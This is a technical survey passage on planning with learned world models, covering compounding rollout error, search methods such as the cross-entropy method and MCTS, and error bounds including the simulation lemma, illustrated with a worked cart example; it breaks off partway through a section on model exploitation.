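# Forward-Model Accuracy and Error Growth in Planning with Learned World Models

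## Forward models, planning by search and multi-step rollouts

A forward model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Engineers have long derived such models by hand from physics and used them to control machines. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have turned to learning them from recorded data, often camera images. The term "world model" has come into use for a forward model together with the parts that connect it to what a robot or a game-playing program observes. A program can plan with such a model by trying out sequences of actions in it, comparing the predicted outcomes and carrying out the most promising sequence. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces this idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms try out actions on internal models of the world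 before taking them.

A planner chooses actions using a model's predictions, so a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong action. When planning with learned models performs poorly, the usual explanation is that small errors accumulate over long predictions. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this explanation is too simple because search can fail even with a perfect model.

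### States, latent states and rollouts

At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which contains everything that bears on what happens next. For a cart on a track that means its position and its velocity. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment moves on:

$$s_{t+1} = f^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $f^*$ stands for the true dynamics. (Where chance plays a part, $f^*$ gives a probability distribution over next states, and some learned models predict a distribution too.) The agent seldom sees $s_t$ itself. It receives an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and one image shows where the cart is but not how fast it is rolling. An encoder compresses the observation, or a short run of observations, into a vector called the latent state, $z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t)$. The learned forward model $f$ then predicts in that compressed space:

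$$\hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks a prediction. If the agent can read the state directly, the encoder drops out and $z_t$ is simply $s_t$.

An inverse model infers the action taken between two successive latent states, $\hat a_t = \mathrm{inv}(z_t, z_{t+1})$. Planning systems mostly use it as an extra training signal, because if the action can be recovered from the latent states, they must have kept some information about what the action changed.

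Training a forward model is, at its simplest, ordinary supervised learning. The researcher takes a log of observations and actions and adjusts $f$ to make $\|f(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2$ small on average. Every input in this procedure comes from a real observation. A planner uses the model differently. It encodes the present observation once, $\hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0)$, and from then on feeds the model its own output:

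$$\hat z_{k+1} = f(\hat z_k, a_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, H-1$$

This chain is a rollout, and $H$ is the rollout horizon. The training-rollout mismatch is that, from the second step onward, the model receives predicted states, which may never have appeared in its training data.

The one-step error is $\|f(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\|$, measured from a true state. The $k$-step error is $\|\hat z_k - z_k\|$, where $z_k$ encodes what the agent observes after executing the same $k$ actions. A one-step test resets the model to the true state at every time step, whereas a rollout continues from the model's own predictions, so a model can have a low one-step error and a high $k$-step error. This growth in error is called compounding error. A model with no one-step error would have no multi-step error either. But Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning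 from Pixels* that for a model of limited capacity, the best one-step predictor is in general not the best multi-step predictor.

### Where the latent state comes from

An error measured in latent units has no physical scale, so a low error can be misleading. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector and the forward model always outputs that vector, the training loss is zero, but the model is useless for planning because every plan appears to end in the same place. This failure is called representation collapse, and it is a risk for any system that trains the encoder and forward model together on latent prediction alone.

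The threat is greatest for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA learns to predict the latent state of a future observation rather than its pixels, so it need not use capacity on textures and backgrounds that no action affects. But because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the image, nothing forces the encoder to keep any information about it. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) name two prominent remedies: use a pretrained encoder, or add a penalty that keeps the latent states spread out.

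The systems that recur in this literature differ first of all in how they settle this matter.

- PlaNet controls simulated bodies, among them a running cheetah and a walker, from camera images. Hafner and colleagues trained its latent state with a decoder that has to redraw the image, and with a predictor of rewards. The planner itself never draws a picture.
- MuZero plays Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being told the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict rewards, values and good moves, and put no other demand on its latent state. They aimed at value equivalence: the model should give the right total reward for a sequence of actions, whether or not its internal states resemble the real ones.
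- TD-MPC2 is a planner for continuous control. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, combined latent prediction with reward and value prediction, used no decoder, and ran the result on 104 tasks with a single set of hyperparameters.
- DINO-WM borrows its eyes. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, froze DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and trained only a forward model on top of it.
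- V-JEPA 2-AC follows the same recipe with video. Its makers, in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), froze an encoder trained on internet-scale video and added a predictor that takes actions as input. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, put the robot video behind that predictor at under 62 hours. The system drives real Franka robot arms.
- LeWorldModel, or LeWM, learns encoder and forward model together from raw pixels, with 15 million parameters on one graphics processor. To prevent collapse, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, project the latent states onto 1,024 random directions and penalise any departure from a bell curve along each. Their closest predecessor, PLDM, has seven loss terms, one of them an inverse-model loss.

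### Two ways to score a plan

A planner needs a number for each candidate sequence of actions. Where the task is to reach a goal, the user supplies an observation of it, $o_g$, and the planner compares the end of the rollout with the encoded goal:

$$C(a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2, \qquad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g)$$

DINO-WM and LeWM score a plan by the distance in latent space between its predicted outcome and the goal, and a lower score is better. The goal can be given as a photograph of the finished job, so no one has to define a reward. However, the score is only useful if latent distance tracks progress on the task. Hu and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how close an outcome is to the goal, for instance when success depends on an object's exact position and orientation.

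The other score adds up predicted rewards $\hat r$ along the rollout and appends a terminal value function $\hat V$, a learned estimate of all the reward still to come after the last imagined step:

$$G(a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r(\hat z_k, a_k) + \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat z_H)$$

A higher score is better, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. TD-MPC2 uses this score with a horizon of only three steps, so much of the score comes from the value function. PlaNet sums the rewards without a value function, so nothing beyond its horizon counts toward the score. A terminal value allows a shorter rollout, which leaves less room for errors to compound, but the value function is itself learned, and its input is the final predicted state, the most error-prone in the rollout.

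### A cart and a slightly wrong model

In this example, a cart has position $x$ in metres and velocity $v$ in metres per second. Each step lasts one second, and the action $a$ is a push that changes the velocity. Friction removes a tenth of the velocity per step, so the true new velocity is $0.9v + a$. The learned model leaves out friction and predicts $v + a$. In both the real system and the model, the new position is the old position plus the new velocity. The cart starts at $x = 0$, rolling at 1 m/s, and must be at rest at $x = 3$ after three steps. The cost is the squared distance from this target in position and velocity, $(x - 3)^2 + v^2$. The state is fully visible, so there is no encoder.

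| Plan | Pushes | Predicted end ($x$, $v$) | Predicted cost | Actual end ($x$, $v$) | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, −1, −1 | 3.00, 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.25, −0.36 | 0.69 |
| B | +1, −1, −0.5 | 3.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75, 0.14 | 0.08 |
| C | 0, 0, −1 | 2.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.44, −0.27 | 2.51 |

The planner picks A, which the model predicts will be perfect. In reality the cart stops short and rolls backwards, and B would have been far better. The model still has some use, since it correctly ranks C last.

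When the model starts from the true state at each step of plan A, its predicted next position is off by 0.10, 0.19 and 0.07 metres. In the rollout, the errors are 0.10, 0.39 and 0.75 metres. The velocity error carries over from step to step, and every later step adds it to the position again.

Plans A and B in the table have the same prediction error, 0.75 metres and 0.36 m/s in the same direction. The error hides A's miss, but it makes B look worse than it is, because friction carries B towards the mark. We therefore need to know the error's direction relative to the goal, as well as its size, to tell which plan the planner will wrongly choose.

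### Continuous actions: the cross-entropy method and replanning

Three candidates are enough for a table but not for a robot. With continuous actions there are infinitely many sequences, and planners sample them. The simplest method, random shooting, draws many sequences at random and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method (CEM) improves on it by learning where to sample:

1. Start from a bell-shaped distribution over whole action sequences, centred on zero.
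2. Draw a few hundred sequences from it.
3. Roll each one out in the forward model and compute its score.
4. Keep the best few, the "elites".
5. Move the centre and the spread of the distribution to match the elites.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the centre of the final distribution as the plan.

Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences per round and keep 30 elites. They run up to 30 rounds on their block-pushing task and 10 elsewhere, with a horizon of five model steps. A single block-pushing plan can therefore require up to 45,000 calls to the forward model, which is why the speed of a latent model matters so much. TD-MPC2 uses a method closely related to CEM that weights good candidates by their predicted return. It draws 512 sequences, keeps 64, takes some of its candidates from a learned policy, and starts each search from the result of the previous one.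 None of these methods guarantees the best plan, even under the model's own predictions, and all of them work less well as the number of action dimensions grows.

A differentiable forward model also permits gradient descent on the actions. With DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues got 28% success on block pushing using gradient descent, against 86% using CEM. Any strong optimiser risks model exploitation, where the planner chooses a plan because the model mispredicts its outcome. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that predicted error kept falling after real execution had stopped improving.

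Once the search returns a plan, the agent can execute all of it without checking the results, which control engineers call open-loop use. Or it can execute the first action, observe the result and plan again. This closed-loop scheme is model predictive control (MPC), and *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) presents it as central to LeCun's proposed architecture. There, a world model rolls candidate actions forward, a cost module scores the predicted futures, and the agent takes one step before planning again.

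Replanning rescues the cart. After the first push it is at 1.90 metres, moving at 1.90 m/s, where the model had predicted 2 and 2. Planning again over the two remaining pushes, the model still narrowly prefers −1, −1. After the second push the cart is at 2.61 metres, moving at 0.71 m/s. From there the model predicts a cost of 0.55 for a last push of −1 and 0.08 for −0.5, so the planner switches to the ending of plan B. The actual cost drops from 0.69 to 0.08 although the model is exactly as wrong as before. (The horizon shrinks here because the cart has a deadline; MPC more often keeps it fixed and slides it forward.)

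Planning can be more or less closed-loop, depending on how often the agent replans. PlaNet replans at every step. LeWM groups five environment steps into one model step and executes all five model steps of its plan before using a new observation, so it acts without feedback for 25 environment steps. On tasks with a budget of 50 steps, it can search only twice. Zhou and colleagues compared the two extremes on a navigation task in which the agent has to pass through a door. DINO-WM succeeded in 74% of trials when it executed its CEM plan without correction and in 96% when it replanned.

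"Open-loop" also describes a test of the model alone, without a planner. Researchers feed the model a recorded sequence of actions and compare its rollout with the recorded observations. A planner may propose actions quite unlike the recorded ones, so a good score on this test does not guarantee that the model will work well for planning.

### Discrete actions: Monte Carlo tree search

In chess or an Atari game the agent chooses from a short list of moves, and the possible futures form a tree. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows that tree selectively. Each simulation has four phases, which *Beyond Games* (2023) sets out as follows. In selection, the search walks down from the root, the present position, choosing an action at every node until it reaches the edge of the tree. In expansion, it adds new nodes there. In evaluation, it estimates their value. In backpropagation, it passes that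 value back up the path and updates the running averages. A standard rule for selection picks the action with the highest

$$\frac{W(s,a)}{N(s,a)} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $W$ counts the wins found so far after action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s,a)$ the times the search has tried that action, $N(s)$ the visits to the state, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second grows for moves that the search has neglected.

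Classical game programs use the rules of the game to compute each new node exactly. MuZero uses a learned forward model instead. It encodes the current position into a latent state, and each expansion applies the forward model once to predict the next latent state and a reward. Another network predicts a value and a list of promising moves from the latent state. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks an action with probability proportional to how often the search visited it. A node ten moves deep is therefore the end of a ten-step rollout and includes any error accumulated over those steps. Its value is backed up to the root and influences the decision. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the model on unrolled sequences of five steps.

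### Searching now or training beforehand

CEM and MCTS plan once the agent reaches a new situation. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2022) calls this decision-time planning and contrasts it with background planning, which uses the model earlier to produce imagined experience for training a policy. Background planning goes back to Dyna, from around 1990, and its best-known modern form is the Dreamer systems that followed PlaNet. At run time, the trained policy maps observations directly to actions, so the agent can act without the model.

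In background planning, model error distorts the policy's training data, and the resulting flaws remain in the policy in every later situation. In decision-time planning, it distorts the current choice, but the agent may be able to recover after the next observation. Search can also be given a new goal without retraining, which is the main advantage claimed for DINO-WM and related methods. MuZero and TD-MPC2 combine the two approaches by training a policy and using it to guide the search.

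### The test tasks

Much of the evidence comes from four simulated benchmarks. In PushT, the block-pushing task above, the agent is a dot that must move a T-shaped block into a given position and orientation. It can only push the block, so the result depends on how the two make contact. In TwoRoom, a dot must travel from one room to a target in another through the single door in the wall between them. In OGBench-Cube, a robot arm must pick up a cube and set it down at a target. Meta-World is a collection of 50 manipulation tasks, such as opening a window or picking an object from a bin, that share the same robot body and four-dimensional action space.

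Success rates on these tasks depend heavily on how far away the goal is. In TwoRoom and OGBench-Cube, Maes and colleagues start from a state in a recorded trajectory and use the state 25 time steps later as the goal, which guarantees that the goal is reachable and fairly near. *LeWAM* (2026) compares LeWM with its own model, which is trained to predict actions as well as latent states. It reports that, with CEM planning for both models, LeWM scores higher on PushT (92.4% versus 84.0%) but lower on the cube task (63.8% versus 86.0%).

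## Mathematical bounds on how one-step errors grow

In the cart example, one-step position errors of at most 0.19 metres grew into an error of 0.75 metres over three steps. How fast errors can grow depends on the size of the one-step error and on how much the dynamics can increase the distance between two nearby states. Together, these quantities give an upper bound on the error of a rollout, and the common claim that rollout errors grow exponentially is usually based on this bound.

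### The deterministic bound

Write $d_k = \|\hat z_k - z_k\|$ for the rollout error after $k$ steps. The derivation needs two assumptions. Along the true trajectory, the one-step error never exceeds some number $e$:

$$\|f(z_k, a_k) - z_{k+1}\| \le e$$

And the forward model is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$, which means that one step can widen the gap between two states by a factor of at most $K$:

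$$\|f(z, a) - f(z', a)\| \le K\,\|z - z'\|$$

If $K = 1.1$, a gap can grow by up to 10% per step. The model is a contraction if $K$ is below 1, meaning that every gap shrinks with each step.

The rollout starts from the encoded observation, so $d_0 = 0$. For each later step:

$$
\begin{aligned}
d_{k+1} &= \|f(\hat z_k, a_k) - z_{k+1}\| \\
&= \|f(\hat z_k, a_k) - f(z_k, a_k) + f(z_k, a_k) - z_{k+1}\| \\
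&\le \|f(\hat z_k, a_k) - f(z_k, a_k)\| + \|f(z_k, a_k) - z_{k+1}\| \\
&\le K d_k + e
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line adds and subtracts the prediction that the model would have made from the true state. The third line is the triangle inequality. It splits the error into an old part, which the model has carried forward and perhaps stretched, and a new part, which is the ordinary one-step error. Starting from zero, this gives $d_1 \le e$, then $d_2 \le Ke + e$, then $d_3 \le K^2e + Ke + e$, and after $h$ steps:

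$$d_h \le e\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{h-1})$$

The sum equals $(K^h - 1)/(K - 1)$, or $h$ when $K = 1$. When $K$ is above 1, the first step's error counts most because the $h-1$ later steps can each amplify it. *SJEPA* (2026) adds a term, $K^h d_0$, if the starting state is wrong by $d_0$.

For a one-step error of $e = 0.01$, the bound comes to:

| $K$ | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
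| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.088 | 0.099 | levels off at 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | linear |
| 1.1 | 0.061 | 0.57 | 11.6 | exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 66.5 | 12.8 million | exponential |

At five steps, the bounds in the four rows differ by a factor of about three, so the choice of row matters little for a planner with a short horizon. At fifty steps, the bound in the last row is uninformative because it exceeds the distance between any two states of a real system. A better model also helps less when $K$ is large. At $K = 1$, halving $e$ doubles the number of steps before the bound reaches a given size. At $K = 1.1$, it adds about seven steps in a long rollout, and at $K = 1.5$ it adds fewer than two.

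*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) treats $K > 1$ as the normal case for chaotic systems and contact-rich manipulation. In manipulation, for example, a fingertip may catch the edge of a block and turn it, while a fingertip a millimetre away would slide past. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, find $K = 2$ even in a simple grid world with obstacles. If two agents side by side both try to move up and an obstacle blocks one of them, their Manhattan distance grows from 1 to 2.

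The derivation used the $K$ of the learned model. Adding and subtracting $f^*(\hat z_k, a_k)$ instead gives the same formula with the $K$ of the true dynamics, which is the version that *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves. With the model's constant, the one-step error has to be small only on the true trajectory, where a researcher can measure it from recorded data. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) uses this form, partly because it does not assume that the compressed latent state obeys exact dynamics of its own. The version with the true constant requires a small error at the *predicted* states, where the training-rollout mismatch applies. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) attributes the difficulty to violating supervised learning's assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution.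 A rollout can therefore be unstable even in a stable environment, because predicted states can move away from the training data to regions where the model may behave erratically.

For the cart, the frictionless model has $K \approx 1.62$, because any gap in velocity also becomes a gap in position. Along plan A, the largest one-step error is 0.27, with position and velocity combined into one distance. The bound on the error after three steps is $0.27 \times (1 + 1.62 + 2.62) \approx 1.41$, and the actual error is 0.83.

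### When the dynamics are random

When transitions are random, the model predicts a distribution over next states, so the proof requires a distance between distributions. Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this is the smallest average distance the earth must be moved to turn one heap into the other.

They explain the choice of the Wasserstein distance with an example. The environment moves a point left or right at random by $c_1$, and the model moves it left or right by $c_2$. The Wasserstein distance between the two predictions is $|c_1 - c_2|$, so a slightly wrong model has a small error. Whenever the two constants differ, total variation (the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place) is 1 and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is infinite, so neither measures how far off the model is.

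Suppose that the model's one-step Wasserstein error is at most $\Delta$ for every state and action. Then for any fixed sequence of $n$ actions, the error after $n$ steps is at most

$$\Delta \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \bar K^{\,i}, \qquad \bar K = \min(K_{\text{model}}, K_{\text{true}})$$

Asadi and colleagues prove the bound with the same add-and-subtract step. They can use the smaller constant because they assume the one-step error is small everywhere, so both versions of the argument hold.

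No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose the true system multiplies a number by $K$ at each step, and the model multiplies by $K$ and then adds $\Delta$. The errors all have the same sign, and after $n$ steps the gap between the model's prediction and the true value equals the bound exactly.

The formula suggests training models with a small $K$. Asadi and colleagues tried this by capping the network's weights on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Policies trained inside the model did best at an intermediate cap. That fits the theory, since a very smooth network cannot follow the real dynamics, so $\Delta$ rises as $K$ falls.

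### The simulation lemma

A planner cares about states only because rewards depend on them. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, goes from one-step model error straight to error in value. Fix a policy, and compare its value $V$ in the real environment with its value $\hat V$ in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The model's rewards are off by at most $\epsilon_R$. Its transition probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon_T$, where $\epsilon_T$ adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states and so equals twice the total variation. Then, from every starting state:

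$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof uses the recursion that a state's value is the current reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. At each step, the model's predicted reward can be off by up to $\epsilon_R$. The model can also assign up to $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability to wrong next states, each of which can change the predicted future value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest value any state can have. The remaining error is in the next state's value, discounted by $\gamma$. Summing the discounted reward and transition errors over all future steps multiplies both by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

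The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter: 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. In their survey, Luo and colleagues read the lemma as quadratic in this horizon and give that as the reason some methods keep imagined rollouts below ten steps. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, reads it as linear and calls linear growth the best one can hope for in general. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) writes the transition term as $\gamma\,\epsilon_T V_{\max} / (2(1-\gamma))$, which is the same bound with one horizon factor included in $V_{\max}$, the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. Both readings are correct, since the error grows quadratically in units of reward but linearly as a share of the best achievable value. Jiang adds that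 popular model-free methods often do worse on the relative measure, which makes it harder to explain why learned models have a reputation for compounding errors.

If a model has perfect rewards but puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place at every step, then $\epsilon_T = 0.02$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 0.9 and the highest possible value is 10, so the guarantee is useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 99 and the highest possible value is 100. Misplacing 1.02% of the probability would push the bound past 100, where it gives no information because two values between 0 and 100 can never differ by more than 100.

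### A tight version

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced much of this pessimism to double counting. The usual proof charges the model for another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, without end, so after 150 steps it has misplaced 150% of the probability. A simple repair is to cap the total at 100%, as *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) does. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the real and the modelled futures still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ is left. In the example that is 37% after 100 steps, where the old count leaves nothing. Their bound compares the true discount with a smaller one, $\tilde\gamma$, which shrinks by the same fraction:

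$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\tilde\gamma}, \qquad \tilde\gamma = \gamma\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon_T}{2}\right)$$

For the same model with 1% of its probability misplaced:

| Discount | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 (9%) | 0.83 (8%) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 (99%) | 49.7 (50%) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 (999%) | 909 (91%) |

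A two-state example attains the new bound exactly. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has probability $\epsilon_T/2$ per step of slipping permanently into a state with zero reward. This has the same effect as lowering the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1% slip probability lowers the effective discount factor to 0.9801 and cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that because the bound is tight, further gains must come from changing what the model learns to predict.

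A planner picks the policy that looks best in the model, so bounding the value error for one fixed policy is not enough. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy's true value falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the value error, since the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with a model that is 99% right, twice the tight bound is 99.5 out of 100, so even the best possible version of the lemma guarantees almost nothing when optimising over a hundred-step horizon.

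The bound is much tighter for short plans. Lobel and Parr also give a version for a fixed number of undiscounted steps. With 1% of probability misplaced, it allows a value error of 0.1 out of 5 over five steps and 10.5 out of 50 over fifty. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* notes that the planner still picks the best candidate despite value error if that candidate beats the second best by more than twice the error.

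All these versions assume a limit on the error over every state and action, which Luo and colleagues note is hard to achieve or even to assess. They also give a version that uses the average error on the training data, measured by KL divergence. This version adds a second term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Both terms enter as square roots and are multiplied by the quadratic horizon factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the model term alone exceeds the highest possible value once the average divergence passes about 0.00005, and the policy term does so at about 0.00001. A planner searches for actions that the data-collecting policy did not take, so this guarantee covers very little of what the planner does.

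### Whether the one-step loss is to blame

Jiang asks why learned models are known for compounding errors when, in theory, their errors accumulate no faster than those of other methods. Jiang suggests a possible explanation, that the problem is the wrong kind of one-step error rather than its accumulation.

The lemma requires a small total-variation error. One way to achieve this is to use maximum likelihood to train a model that outputs probabilities. With enough data and a rich enough class of models, the KL divergence from the true probabilities becomes small, and Pinsker's inequality then guarantees a small total variation. But few deep-learning systems are trained this way. Most predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the real one, and a small squared distance doesn't guarantee a small total variation. If the cart really stops at 2.250 metres and the model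 predicts 2.251, the two distributions don't overlap, so their total variation is 1, the same as it would be for a much larger miss. The lemma then gives no useful bound on the error at any later step.

As evidence, Jiang cites Talvitie (2017), who found that models trained on raw pixels easily produce configurations that the real system can never reach, and that errors often accumulate badly afterwards. A model with low total-variation error would produce reachable configurations most of the time.

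Yet planning with such models often works, which Jiang explains by smoothness. If nearby states have similar values, in the sense that $|\hat V(s) - \hat V(s')| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$, then a next-state error of $e$ misstates the value of that state by at most $Le$, and the value error over the whole future is at most $\gamma L e/(1-\gamma)$. Because these bounds are proportional to $e$, it makes sense to minimise squared error.

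Linear control satisfies the condition when the true dynamics are a matrix, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, because squared error then coincides with maximum likelihood and values change smoothly with the state. Navigation through a doorway satisfies it less well, because a point just inside the opening and a point just behind the wall may be a centimetre apart but differ in value by many steps.

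This account has more in common with the Lipschitz bound than it first appears. Asadi and colleagues prove that if rewards change by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance, then the value function has a slope of at most $K_R/(1-\gamma K)$. Put that slope in place of $L$ and Jiang's expression becomes

$$\frac{\gamma\,K_R\,e}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}$$

which is exactly the bound on value error that Asadi and colleagues derive by adding up rollout errors step by step. So the stretching of errors has not gone away. It has moved into the steepness of the value function, and the formula holds only while $\gamma K < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that means $K$ below about 1.01, which rules out most of what *Beyond Myopic World Models* has in mind.

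Jiang's version has a practical advantage because it requires the values in the *model* to be smooth, and a researcher can examine those, whereas the real environment's constants are unknown. The note also gives counterexamples to the obvious alternative of training on predicted rewards, as MuZero does.

### One-step and direct predictors in linear systems

One way to avoid the errors caused by feeding predictions back into the model is to use a direct multi-step predictor, which takes the current state and a sequence of $h$ actions and outputs the state $h$ steps ahead in a single prediction. *Beyond Myopic World Models* argues for this approach because its error bound is lower than that of repeated one-step prediction whenever the direct error at the endpoint is smaller than $e(1 + K + \dots + K^{h-1})$. However, this compares only upper bounds, and the method with the lower bound need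 not have the lower error.

Somalwar, Lee and colleagues compare the errors themselves for linear systems. *Learning with Imperfect Models* (2025) compares a rolled-out one-step model with a direct predictor, which fits a separate matrix for every step of the horizon. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) extends the analysis to a compromise between the two, a one-step model trained on the error of its whole rollout. The system is stable and follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + \text{noise}$, where $u_t$ is the action. All three models learn from the same $N$ observations.

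When the predictor sees the full state, the avoidable error of all three models shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but the constant is smallest for the one-step model, larger for the compromise and largest for the direct predictor. The one-step model relies on the same law holding at every step, and its training targets contain noise from only one step. The direct predictor has to learn $h$ matrices from targets that contain the accumulated noise of many steps, and its disadvantage grows with the horizon.

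The order reverses when the predictor's input contains only part of the state, such as a single image that doesn't show the cart's speed. Some error then remains however much data there is, and it is smallest for the direct predictor and largest for the one-step model. This follows because the direct predictor can use any linear map from the present observation to the future ones, while the compromise is limited to the best maps given by powers of a single matrix. The one-step model also uses powers of a single matrix, but that matrix is chosen only for its accuracy one step ahead.

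Somalwar and colleagues give an example of how bad this can get. The true system has two variables whose disturbances decay at a rate governed by the factor 0.9, and the predictor receives only a noisy reading of the first. With unlimited data, the fitted one-step coefficient is 0.99. In a rollout, the predicted value therefore shrinks by only 1% per step and persists long after the real one has faded.

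The same paper also uses the predictors for model predictive control. On one partly observed system, with a planning horizon of 20, only the controller built on the direct predictor kept the system stable. On a fully observed system, the one-step model again beat the compromise. The compromise also had a higher control cost than the direct predictor, despite predicting better, so the rankings by prediction error and control cost differed. In a small nonlinear test, with 200 datasets of 300 observations each, the prediction errors followed the same two orderings as in the linear theory.

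This makes the case against one-step models much narrower than the Lipschitz bound suggests. Rolling out a one-step model is the most efficient choice when its state contains all the information relevant to predicting the future. A world model that encodes a single image lacks some of that information, and encoding several recent frames recovers some of it.

### Worst-case bounds and a given trained model

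To apply any of these bounds to a trained network, a researcher needs $e$ and $K$, which are both hard to determine. Testing can underestimate $e$, because the largest error in a test sample may be well below the largest error over all inputs. Researchers usually compute an upper bound on $K$ by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers, but this bound is often far too high.

Even with exact constants, the bounds are usually loose. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) extends the value bound of Asadi and colleagues to models that also learn the reward, and tests it on 525 small artificial problems where all the constants can be calculated. The bound held every time. In the median case, it was about 29 times the real error for linear systems with quadratic rewards and about 286 times for the other family of problems. In a few cases it was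 almost exact, so dividing by a fixed correction factor would not reliably give the real error. The extended bound also requires a condition like $\gamma K < 1$, and the paper leaves open what happens when that condition fails.

Much of the slack in the bound comes from assuming that all errors line up and that every step stretches the gap by the maximum. *Beyond a single latent space* notes that its bound allows for no cancellation between errors. The cart shows the effect of the second assumption. With $K = 1.62$, the bound after 20 steps is about 24,500 times the one-step error, but following the errors through the actual equations gives at most 194 times. The frictionless model cannot stretch a gap by 1.62 at every step, because a velocity gap stays the same size and adds to the position gap once per step. The error therefore grows quadratically, and the bound is exponential only because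 $K$ reduces the dynamics to a single number. The mismatch is sharper in the two-variable system with the factor 0.9, where $K \approx 1.53$ makes the bound grow exponentially even though every disturbance dies out.

A low one-step error also does not show that a rollout will be accurate. For this reason, *SJEPA* recommends that researchers test long rollouts separately, and measured growth curves provide information that no bound does. A bound on the size of an error also does not show whether the error moves a plan towards the goal or away from it, which was the difference between the cart's plans A and B.

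The constants also depend on the units. Measuring the second variable of that two-variable system in units a tenth as large lowers $K$ from 1.53 to 0.95, so the bound levels off, but any error in that variable then counts ten times as much. The units of a latent state depend on how the encoder was trained, so comparing $e$ or $K$ between two world models means little by itself. For example, if the representation collapses, $e = 0$ and the bound is zero at every horizon.

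## Why search favours plans the model gets wrong

The bounds in the previous section apply to a plan chosen before seeing the model's predictions. A planner instead uses those predictions to choose from hundreds or thousands of candidates. A candidate can score well because it is a good plan or because the model overestimates it, so choosing by score also selects for errors that raise the score. This is called model exploitation. It can happen even with one-step plans, where errors cannot compound, and with a model whose errors average out to zero.

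### The best score among many

Suppose one plan is worth 2 and the model scores it correctly. Every other candidate is worth 0, but the model's scores for these plans have independent errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical worthless plan scores close to 0, but the planner compares the good plan with whichever of the others has the highest score.

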